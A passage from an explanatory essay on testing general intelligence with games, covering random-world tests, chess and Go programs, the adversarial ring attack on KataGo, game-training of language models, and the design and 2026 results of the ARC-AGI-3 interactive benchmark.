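All the learning agents scored lower in shorter runs. Their ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which learns slowly because its model is more complex. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when Legg and Veness let it simulate more possible futures before each action.

Legg and Veness took it as a good sign that AIQ ranked the agents in the expected order. This was an easy check to pass, because several of the agents are improved versions of the one below them, and many reasonable collections of learning tasks would probably rank them the same way. A comparison with people would have been harder to pass. Insa-Cabrera's team had also judged its test by whether it gave the expected order, and its test failed that comparison.

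The results also changed little when Legg and Veness used 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, or swapped the order of rewards and observations. This is some evidence that the choice of reference machine matters less in practice than Hibbard's rigged examples suggest. But all these machines are minor variants of one language, and Legg and Veness agreed that other languages needed testing.

They reduced the sampling error by giving competing agents the same programs. If X and Y are the scores of two agents in a random world, the variance of the difference between them is

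Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Comparing two agents takes fewer programs when both play in the same worlds and tend to find the same ones easy. Suppose each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, and the tester wants to measure the difference between their average scores to within one point with 95 percent confidence. With a separate sample for each agent, this takes about 19,200 programs per agent. With the same worlds for both agents and a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, about 1,900 programs are enough. Legg and Veness used 10,000 in most of their tests, and concentrated on the kinds of program where scores varied most.

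### Why random worlds make poor tests

Sampling more worlds gives a more precise average score, but only over the kinds of worlds the generator produces. Legg and Veness inspected some of their worlds and found that those with programs shorter than five symbols were not very interesting, while many with programs of about 30 symbols looked incomprehensible. Almost 40 percent of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. In *FraMoTEC*, Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues objected that methods like this cannot easily generate worlds that are both complex and structured, and that people cannot analyse the results. When an agent fails in a world that nobody understands, the tester learns little about what the agent is missing.

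Tic-tac-toe is a simple game with plenty of structure. One rule about placing a mark applies to all nine squares, and every mark can matter for several lines at once. According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, describing the game in a common game-description language takes about 40 rules. Randomly chosen instructions will hardly ever produce such a set.

Dobrev tried to make random worlds more logical by giving the Turing machines several tapes and letting them call subprograms from different places. The estimate of two or three interesting worlds per thousand applies to these improved machines.

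A tester can instead design a whole family of worlds, as Insa-Cabrera's team did with Good and Evil. Dobrev objected that this reduces the test to one game, in which the player chases something good through a labyrinth and runs from something bad. In Dobrev's view, a program that plays only this game is no more an artificial intelligence than a chess program is. Legg and Veness suggested a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Its worlds would resemble the real one, but the machine would be much harder to build.

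Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also considered a pool of 90 existing games, using the number of rules as a rough measure of complexity. The games would need some adjustment, because a random player does not usually average 0 and some positions are lost whatever the player does. The number of rules is also a poor guide to difficulty. The rules of Go are much easier to learn than those of chess, but Go is still hard to play well.

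Existing games favor agents with human ideas about places, turns and opponents, because people invented them and kept playing the ones they found learnable and interesting. A suite of new games designed by hand has the same bias. Both kinds of game give an agent much more to understand than random programs do, but they aren't a random sample from a defined class of worlds. A tester therefore can't use the formula σ/√N to estimate how well a score on them predicts performance elsewhere.

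## What skill at one board game shows about general ability

A single game can count for at most 2^−K of an agent's universal intelligence, which is almost nothing. A score at chess or tic-tac-toe can show more than that only if it is a proxy for general ability. Using it as a proxy assumes that playing the game well takes certain abilities, such as planning ahead and learning from mistakes, that a program with good results has those abilities, and that they also help in other worlds.

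The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because results come from particular opponents and positions. A program can win nearly every game it is tested on and still play badly against other opponents or in other positions.

### Chess as the fruit fly of artificial intelligence

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, called chess its *Drosophila*, a comparison he credited to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed quickly, are cheap to keep, and share much of their biology with other animals. Chess had fixed rules, clear results and many strong human players to measure programs against. The comparison supports using chess to study methods, but it does not imply that a strong chess program is intelligent.

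The design that eventually won combined look-ahead search with an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is. According to Plaat, Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips examined about 200 million positions a second, and its engineers tuned the evaluation function with help from grandmasters. Kasparov, who could consider only a few positions a second, lost the match 2½ to 3½.

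McCarthy was disappointed because he thought competition had pushed aside the use of chess to study thinking. In a review for *Science* that year, he compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had spent the century breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

Deep Blue is a counterexample to the first premise in its usual form. People need selective planning and a memory for patterns to play chess at that level, but a machine can replace much of both with speed. Tic-tac-toe requires even less. A program can play it perfectly by looking up each move in a table. If the program moves first, the table needs at most 1 + 8 + 48 + 192 + 384 = 633 entries, one for each possible series of replies, and fewer in practice because many games end early. Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, but Deep Blue could still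 play it using fast search.

The premise is more plausible if the program has to discover the game for itself, as in World 2.

### Superhuman Go programs and a simple trap

Go programs provide the best test of the second premise, because they learn mostly from their own games and play far better than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a neural network with a tree search. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play by the estimate of Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

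*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Its strategy is weak by ordinary standards. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo does not defend until it is too late. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and it could beat versions that used as many as ten million visits.

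One of the paper's authors, a strong amateur, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also defeats ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, so the weakness does not come from a programming mistake in KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first by adding hand-written positions based on the attack to the program's practice games, at first in 0.08 percent of them and later in a few tenths of a percent. The second was a more thorough version of this. For nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the retrained KataGo. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a network design that can relate distant points of the board directly, to test whether the weakness came from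 the usual design, which works outwards from small neighbourhoods.

The repaired programs did well against the attacks they had practised against. The ninth one lost only a few percent of those games. New attackers then beat them:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
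| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |

The separate attacker in the last row needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its victim. The vision transformer program, which played at a professional level, lost to the original ring attack.

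Extra search helped KataGo somewhat. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The gift attack also works less well against deep search. In that attack, KataGo gives up two stones for nothing and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It makes this mistake even though its network receives a signal that marks such moves as illegal.

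Unlike any human opponent, these attackers could practise against an opponent that never changed and could query its network about any position. A human champion might show similar weaknesses if somebody could freeze the champion's brain and train against it for months. Stronger evidence against the second premise comes from Tseng and colleagues, who note that anyone who understands the attack can easily teach a novice to defend against it, and that the differences between one ring and another hardly matter to a human player. For KataGo, each variation was almost a new problem, so its excellent results must depend on something narrower than a general grasp of when a group is in danger.

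Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely encounters positions it would not create, much as an agent in World 2 stops reaching most boards once it has found a winning routine.

Professionals were still discussing the weakness in 2026. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid, according to Ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). They play deliberately chaotic moves, and the program follows along until it loses. Ke said this works even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. He described it as exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength. His claim is a player's account, not an experiment, but it agrees with the earlier results.

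A better-known human victory that summer is weaker evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July, according to 강's South Korean newspaper report, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and up to five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he opened the second game with a long, well-studied sequence that left less room for a comeback, and won by 4½ points, so he had lost most of his head start. The match shows that KataGo remains stronger than the best human in ordinary play, even though a much weaker player who knows the trap can beat it.

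### One learning method, separate players

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, seems to support the third premise. The same learning method produced superhuman players of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, each time starting from random play and given the rules but no human games or strategy. Its successor, MuZero, did not use the rules in its search. Instead, it learned a model that predicts the rewards and good moves that follow from an action. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three games and also learned to play 57 Atari video games.

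DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. The Go network outputs a probability for each of 362 moves, one for every point on the board and one for passing. The chess network does the same for 4,672 possible moves. The Go network cannot play chess at all, because none of its outputs represents a chess move. Only the method carried over, and the engineers had to start training again to use it.

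Success at Go was good evidence that the method would work for chess, because very little in it was specific to Go. The same reasoning applies to similar games, in which the program sees the whole board and can practise millions of times. World 2 differs on both points. MuZero's network for Atari games received the last 32 screens, which in World 2 would cover about three crosses, so those screens could leave out noughts from earlier in the game.

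Plaat presents the history of game programs as a movement from specific intelligence towards a somewhat more general kind. The finished players are about equally narrow, but the methods for building them did become more general. Deep Blue's designers put chess knowledge into its evaluation function, while AlphaZero's network learned that knowledge in training.

Whether AlphaZero counts as general therefore depends on whether a tester puts the trained network or the untrained method into the new world. A network trained on chess is a specialist, while the untrained method might count as a general learner. But the method played about 44 million games to master chess, so it would hardly have started to learn in Dobrev's test, where a life lasts 100 games.

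### What chess skill shows about a person

People often assume that strong chess players are clever, and some evidence supports this. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of fluid reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed.

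A correlation of 0.24 is weak. Its square is about 0.06, so any one of these abilities accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in chess skill. If one person is a full standard deviation better at chess than another, the best guess is that their scores on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 differ by 15 × 0.24, or less than four points. For fluid reasoning, the correlation was 0.32 among unranked players and only 0.14 among ranked ones. Chess skill is thus a poorer guide to ability among stronger players, perhaps because they are all fairly able and differ mainly in training.

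The correlation could arise because able people learn chess more easily, because chess makes people more able, or because something else, such as schooling, contributes to both. Teaching experiments help separate these explanations. Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools and found a modest average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation. But almost none of them gave the comparison group another new activity, so the benefit might have come from novelty or extra attention.

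Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments with better comparison groups. In the larger one, 233 children took chess lessons, draughts lessons or ordinary lessons. After 25 hours of teaching, the three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem solving. A trial in 100 English primary schools also found no effect on mathematics a year after the chess lessons ended. If chess skill carried over to other subjects by itself, the children who learned chess should have done better in mathematics than those who didn't.

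Among people, the correlation between chess skill and general ability probably comes mostly from shared causes. A person who learns chess uses the same memory, patience and capacity to learn that they use at school, so doing well at one is weak evidence of doing well at the other. Deep Blue's skill came from its chips, its engineers and its grandmaster advisers. None of these made it better at anything else, so the correlation seen in people doesn't apply to it.

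A game score that indicates general ability within one population can completely fail to indicate it for a newcomer that reaches the same score in a different way. A test made of many worlds has the same weakness, because a system can cram for it.

### Language models and the fork

A language model is more like a person in this respect, since the same network plays tic-tac-toe, solves equations and answers questions about history, so its skill at these tasks could have a shared cause. The early evidence was confusing, however, because models that were good at difficult mathematics made elementary mistakes at tic-tac-toe. In informal games around the end of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost repeatedly in a single conversation to the same fork, a move that creates two threats at once. It once conceded when it could have won on its next move.

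*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this contrast with 412 questions about the best next move. The questions cover ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants: two boards that share a column, two cubes on which a player needs all four corners of one plane, and a five-by-five grid on which four stones have to form a small square. A program generated the positions and the answers. If a player can win at once, only winning moves count as correct. Otherwise, the player has to block an immediate threat or, if there is none, create a fork.

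Most of the models had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. On average they scored 41 percentage points lower on these games than on MATH 500, a set of school mathematics problems, and 5 points lower than on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Two stronger models of the time did better:

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tic-tac-toe | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| Two boards | 83.0% | 72.0% |
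| Two cubes | 52.2% | 58.9% |
| Squares on a grid | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| MATH 500 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 79.6% | 79.8% |

These two models answered each game question only once. With about 100 questions per game, a score near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so most of the differences between the two models could be due to chance.

The smaller models' results on ordinary tic-tac-toe fit the proxy argument better than their average does. They scored about 9 points higher on it than on AIME. The cubes lowered their average, perhaps because the questions describe three-dimensional shapes in words, without a picture. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may come from trouble visualising the board. In three of the four games, the models did best when they could win at once and worst when they had to find a fork. Larger models generally did better on both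 the games and mathematics, as one would expect if the two scores had a common cause.

The answer key marks some good moves as mistakes. In one question, Alice has the top left and bottom middle squares, Bob has the other two squares of the top row, and it is Alice's turn. The key accepts the two bottom corners, which create forks. But Alice can also win by playing the middle left square, which threatens the left column. Bob has to block in the bottom left, which threatens the diagonal through the centre. Alice then blocks in the centre, which gives her two threats, and Bob can't stop both. The key marks the middle left square as a mistake because the fork comes a move later.

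A correct answer can also hide bad reasoning. Mishra and colleagues print part of the reasoning of a model called LIMO on a position where the right move creates a fork. LIMO picked the right move, but it reasoned that the opponent would block one threat and the game would end in a draw. It missed that the player could then complete the other line. LIMO's score on this question therefore doesn't measure planning, because the model had not worked out how the move wins.

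These results do not hold for later models. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew nearly all its tic-tac-toe games against the search player of Lehrach and colleagues, and in 2026 Lehmann and colleagues reported perfect scores on unfamiliar puzzles that require much longer plans than making a fork does. For full-size Go, people still use specialized programs rather than general-purpose language models. 강 describes one of these, KataGo, as the most powerful Go program in existence.

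How well a language model plays is also ambiguous if it can run code. Gemini, for instance, could write the rules as a program and have a search algorithm choose the moves, so its score depends on whether the harness allows this. A tester interested in general ability might reasonably allow it, since writing a program for an unfamiliar game is a more useful skill than playing tic-tac-toe without code.

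### Training on three small games

If game skill and other abilities share a cause in language models, training on games might improve the other abilities too. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The training included no mathematics problems. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move. After each game, each side received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and the training made the reasoning and moves of successful players more likely.

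One difficulty is that the two sides of a game may have unequal chances. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game, and trained on the difference

A = R − b.

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, for example, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning soon shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

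The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of mathematics and two of other knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, some models learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger language model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
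| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Poker alone raised the first model's average to 43.4, so the other two games added only about one point. Liu and colleagues argue that the models learned habits of reasoning that also suit mathematics. They had another language model look for three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions. Similar frequencies are consistent with transfer, but they don't show that the models learned the habit from the games.

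Another explanation is that self-play brought out abilities the models already had. The three models with large gains were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in answering questions. The two models that already had that training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Results from the games also support this explanation. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games, fewer than a player moving at random won. It won almost none at Pig Dice, which was not part of the training. After self-play on tic-tac-toe alone, it won 97.6 percent at Pig Dice. This gain may not be transfer from tic-tac-toe, because the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model also won 97.6 percent without any of this game training.

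Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base and obtained smaller gains. The average over the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. About half of the improvement came from a single test, Minerva Math. The score on AIME 2024 did not change, and the score on AMC 2023 fell by five points, though these competitions have so few questions that one or two answers can produce such changes. The comparison is also imperfect because Feng and colleagues used less computing hardware. Their result supports some transfer but makes the original size of the effect doubtful.

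Their own method also uses GPT-4 to judge the reasoning in each game, giving more credit when it relies on general ideas, such as listing the cases, than when it relies on facts about the game, such as which card beats which. With this addition, training on tic-tac-toe alone raised the average to 40.7, and training on all three games raised it to 43.3. Tic-tac-toe can evidently be used to practise more general reasoning, but the reward for generality came from GPT-4, so the training signal no longer came from the game alone.

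Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, provide the most informative comparison. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on written reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and varied the subject of that reasoning. The three sets that included reasoning had the same amount of text. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Moves in many games, without the reasoning | 28.8 |
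| Mathematics and logic problems | 60.8 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| 29 families of games | 62.5 |

Training on the three small games improved the model about as much as training on ordinary problems did. Learning the right answer format cannot explain this, because training on the moves without the reasoning made the model much worse. The reasoning must have mattered, but it came from a larger model that could already do mathematics. The smaller model may have learned the larger one's general way of reasoning, with the games serving as little more than a way to elicit it.

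Self-play on the three games after this first stage is a cleaner test of what the games add. It raised the average by 1.9 points for this model and by 0.2 to 1.1 points for three others. These gains are much smaller than those in the original experiment, as we would expect if much of the original benefit came simply from learning to write out useful reasoning.

The choice of games affected the results. Li and colleagues had a language model invent 26 new games, checked the code of each against an independent second version, and varied their rules and board sizes. With the amount of training text held fixed, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain over SPIRAL's games was mostly in mathematics. Li and colleagues think this is because many of the new betting and negotiation games use sums or remainders to score a hand, so the larger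 model's reasoning about them contained calculations that the three original games never required. With all 29 families included, playing more than about 1,000 recorded games brought almost no further improvement.

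## Suites of unfamiliar games

A tester can avoid depending on one game by using many, and can keep out specialist programs by choosing games that nobody could prepare for. Jacques Pitrat took a first step in 1968 with a program that read the rules of a board game and then played it. In the early 1990s Barney Pell turned the idea into a contest design called Metagame. He argued that when everyone knows the game in advance, a winning program mostly reflects how well its programmers have analysed that game. In Metagame, programmers submit their programs before a generator produces the new chess-like games that the programs will play.

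### Games that come with their rules

The General Game Playing contest, which Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started in 2005, applied the same principle to a wider range of games. Each program received the rules in a formal logical language shortly before a match and had limited time to study them. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008. It played out many partly random continuations of a game and chose the moves that led to the best results, much like the planner in the scaled-down AIXI.

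The contest tests whether one program can play many games, but it leaves out most of what makes World 2 hard. The written rules give the program a perfect model of each game, so it never has to find out what its actions do or what counts as winning. Given the 40 or so rules of tic-tac-toe, for example, it can search ahead.

Researchers at Maastricht University developed Ludii, a system that contains more than a thousand games. It describes them with ready-made concepts called ludemes, such as a square board or a row of three pieces, so describing tic-tac-toe takes only a few lines. A language like this gives familiar kinds of games short descriptions, as Hibbard's rigged machine did with its single symbol for tic-tac-toe. A sample of games written in it will be biased towards the kinds that people have already invented.

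More recently, *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced gg-bench, a suite of new two-player games invented by a language model. The language model wrote the rules and turned them into programs, and the researchers trained an opponent for each game by self-play. The model under test received the written rules, the state of the board and the legal moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7 to 9 percent of their games, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31 to 36 percent. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results don't show how well current models would do. The results also depend on how well each opponent had learned its game. An advantage of the design is that a stronger language model can write a harder suite.

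### Chollet's definition

Even a large suite does not show how a program came by its skill. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made this part of the definition. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Without its weights and its averaging over ways of training, the formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

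Priors are what the system already knew about the task, and experience is the information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not get from either.

Suppose two programs both learn to win 90 percent of their tic-tac-toe games, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. If their priors are negligible and everything else is equal, the first is about a thousand times as intelligent on this task by Chollet's standard. A specialist program that plays perfectly from the first game shows almost no intelligence by the same standard, because its built-in rules already contain the solution and its generalisation difficulty is therefore close to zero.

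Υ scores these programs very differently. It adds up the rewards regardless of where the skill came from, so the specialist gets full credit for tic-tac-toe, and a slow learner loses only the rewards it missed while learning. Υ also covers every computable world, whereas Chollet left the range of tasks to the tester and recommended tasks that people can do. Nobody can calculate either measure exactly, because both use description lengths.

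Chollet's paper introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the test-taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The test-taker then has to apply the same change to a new grid. These puzzles are static, so they do not test whether an agent can explore.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3, the interactive suite of games that Tycho plays. According to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the suite has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

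On each turn the agent receives a picture of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, or several pictures if something is moving, and takes one action. A game can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing changes while the agent thinks. The Foundation tells a language model in the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but does not explain the rules or what counts as winning.

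The Foundation set up a small game studio to make the games. Its designers could rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry, gravity, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They could not use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels and combines several rules. The first level is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later levels build on what the player has learned.

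To check that a game was new, the designers compared it with others by the length of the programs that solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games with separate solutions of 400 and 600 lines would probably be too similar if one 500-line program could solve both.

This is an imaginative use of description length, but the threshold is very lenient. Half the combined length is the average of the two lengths, so it never exceeds the longer one. In the example, the 500-line program also solves the second game, so the 600-line solution was longer than it needed to be. If the separate solutions were already as short as possible, the test could reject a pair only if both had the same length and the joint program was no longer than either, so two games that shared 90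 percent of their code would pass. The games' novelty therefore depends more on the designers' judgement than on this test.

The Foundation's designers also rejected games that a player could win by luck. They let programs press buttons at random for up to a million steps and accepted a level only if a random player would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries. They made some exceptions for first levels, and in one public game a random player solves the first level once in 355 tries. Dobrev's 2018 filter did the reverse. It kept a world only if a random player won at least one game there, which guarantees that an agent will sometimes win by chance and can learn from the victory.

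World 2 has the same basic design, in which an agent has to discover the rules by acting, but differs in most of the details:

| | World 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | One | 135 |
| What the agent sees | Five lamps, two of which describe one square | A picture of 4,096 cells |
| Actions | Eight combinations of three checkboxes | Up to five keys, undo, and a click on any cell |
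| Rules | Not given | Not given |
| Sign of success | A lamp marked "Victory" | Reaching the next level |
| Chance | Tom moves at random | None |
| Hidden state | Most of the board | Some, such as a limit on moves |
| Random play | Wins about 58% of games, with crosses in random empty squares | Solves a level at most once in 10,000 tries, apart from some first levels |
| People | Students failed in 45 minutes | At least two of ten testers finished each game |
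| Score | Wins, draws and losses | Number of actions compared with people |

In World 2, the agent has to reason about chance and remember what it cannot see. In ARC-AGI-3, it sees far more at once, but it has to work out what the picture represents and what to aim for.

### Counting actions against people

The Foundation reduces Chollet's "experience" to a single count, the number of actions an agent takes the first time it plays a game. This total includes actions taken to explore or to carry out a plan, but not thinking.

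The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre. They had no instructions and could try each game only once. For each level, the Foundation set the baseline at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values when the number of people was even.

The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the number the agent takes. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. An agent that beats the baseline can score above 100 percent. The limit is 115 percent according to the paper's text, but its formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132 percent.

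Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The following invented example has five levels, like those in the Foundation's paper, and uses the 115 percent limit.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
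| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.90 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 32.7 percent for the game. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, in this case 10/15. The suite's score is the average over all games.

The Foundation stops an agent that has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. Because the levels come in a fixed order, the agent also loses every later level. The Foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, but this is true only for the level itself, where an agent that slow could get at most 4 percent. An agent that matches people on four levels out of five but needs six times as many actions on level 2 would score 87 percent without the limit and 6.7 percent with it.

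A score of 100 percent is also above average human performance. When the Foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

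### From half a percent to 100

In the summer of 2025, before the full release, the Foundation ran a competition with three hidden games. The winner, a program from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 percent by learning which actions changed the picture and then exploring as many of them as it could. When the full suite appeared, the best language model scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private games.

Eight months later, a model had a perfect score. The table combines the Foundation's launch scores, the dated list in ARC Prize's *Results*, and figures for separate harnesses from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The standard harness is the same for every model, while the provider's harness uses features the developer built for its own model.

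| Listed in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list gives one score per model without naming the harness. The last four entries must come from the providers' harnesses, because those models score much lower with the standard harness.

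The July jump came as Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

With the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Once a leading model had worked out how a game operated, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

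Astra's notes suggest that it did this by recording positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand of its own. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. The notes resemble the small parts from which Dobrev planned to build a model of World 2, but Astra found suitable parts for each game without a designer who knew the answer.

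Scores on the older puzzles were a poor guide to these results. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, both scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4 percent and Inkling scored 2.6 percent. The harness may explain some of this gap, but two systems with similar scores on static puzzles can still perform very differently when they have to explore.

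ARC Prize also runs a competition on the fully private games. Entries must be open-source programs that run without internet access, which excludes the commercial models. The first mid-year prize went to another Tufa Labs program, which ARC Prize describes as a small open language model that plays by writing and running code. ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. That score, achieved with openly available parts, is far higher than any commercial model's score in July, although the two tests use different games.

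### What the harness changed

With the standard harness, a model has to keep its own notes. OpenAI found two reasons why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly with it. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn from the record of moves and its brief comments. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only 42 pictures fit. Some levels take a person about 50 actions, so the model could lose the beginning of a level before it reached the end.

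OpenAI kept the private reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games, with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

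| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, provider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

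The model's score varies greatly with the amount of reasoning under the standard harness, but hardly at all under the provider's. Under the standard harness, the model also scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because that harness keeps its whole visible reply. A model that doesn't reason in private may write more of its thoughts in that reply, where it can read them on the next turn.

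Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily exaggerate how fast the models improved. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months, which is still a very large improvement.

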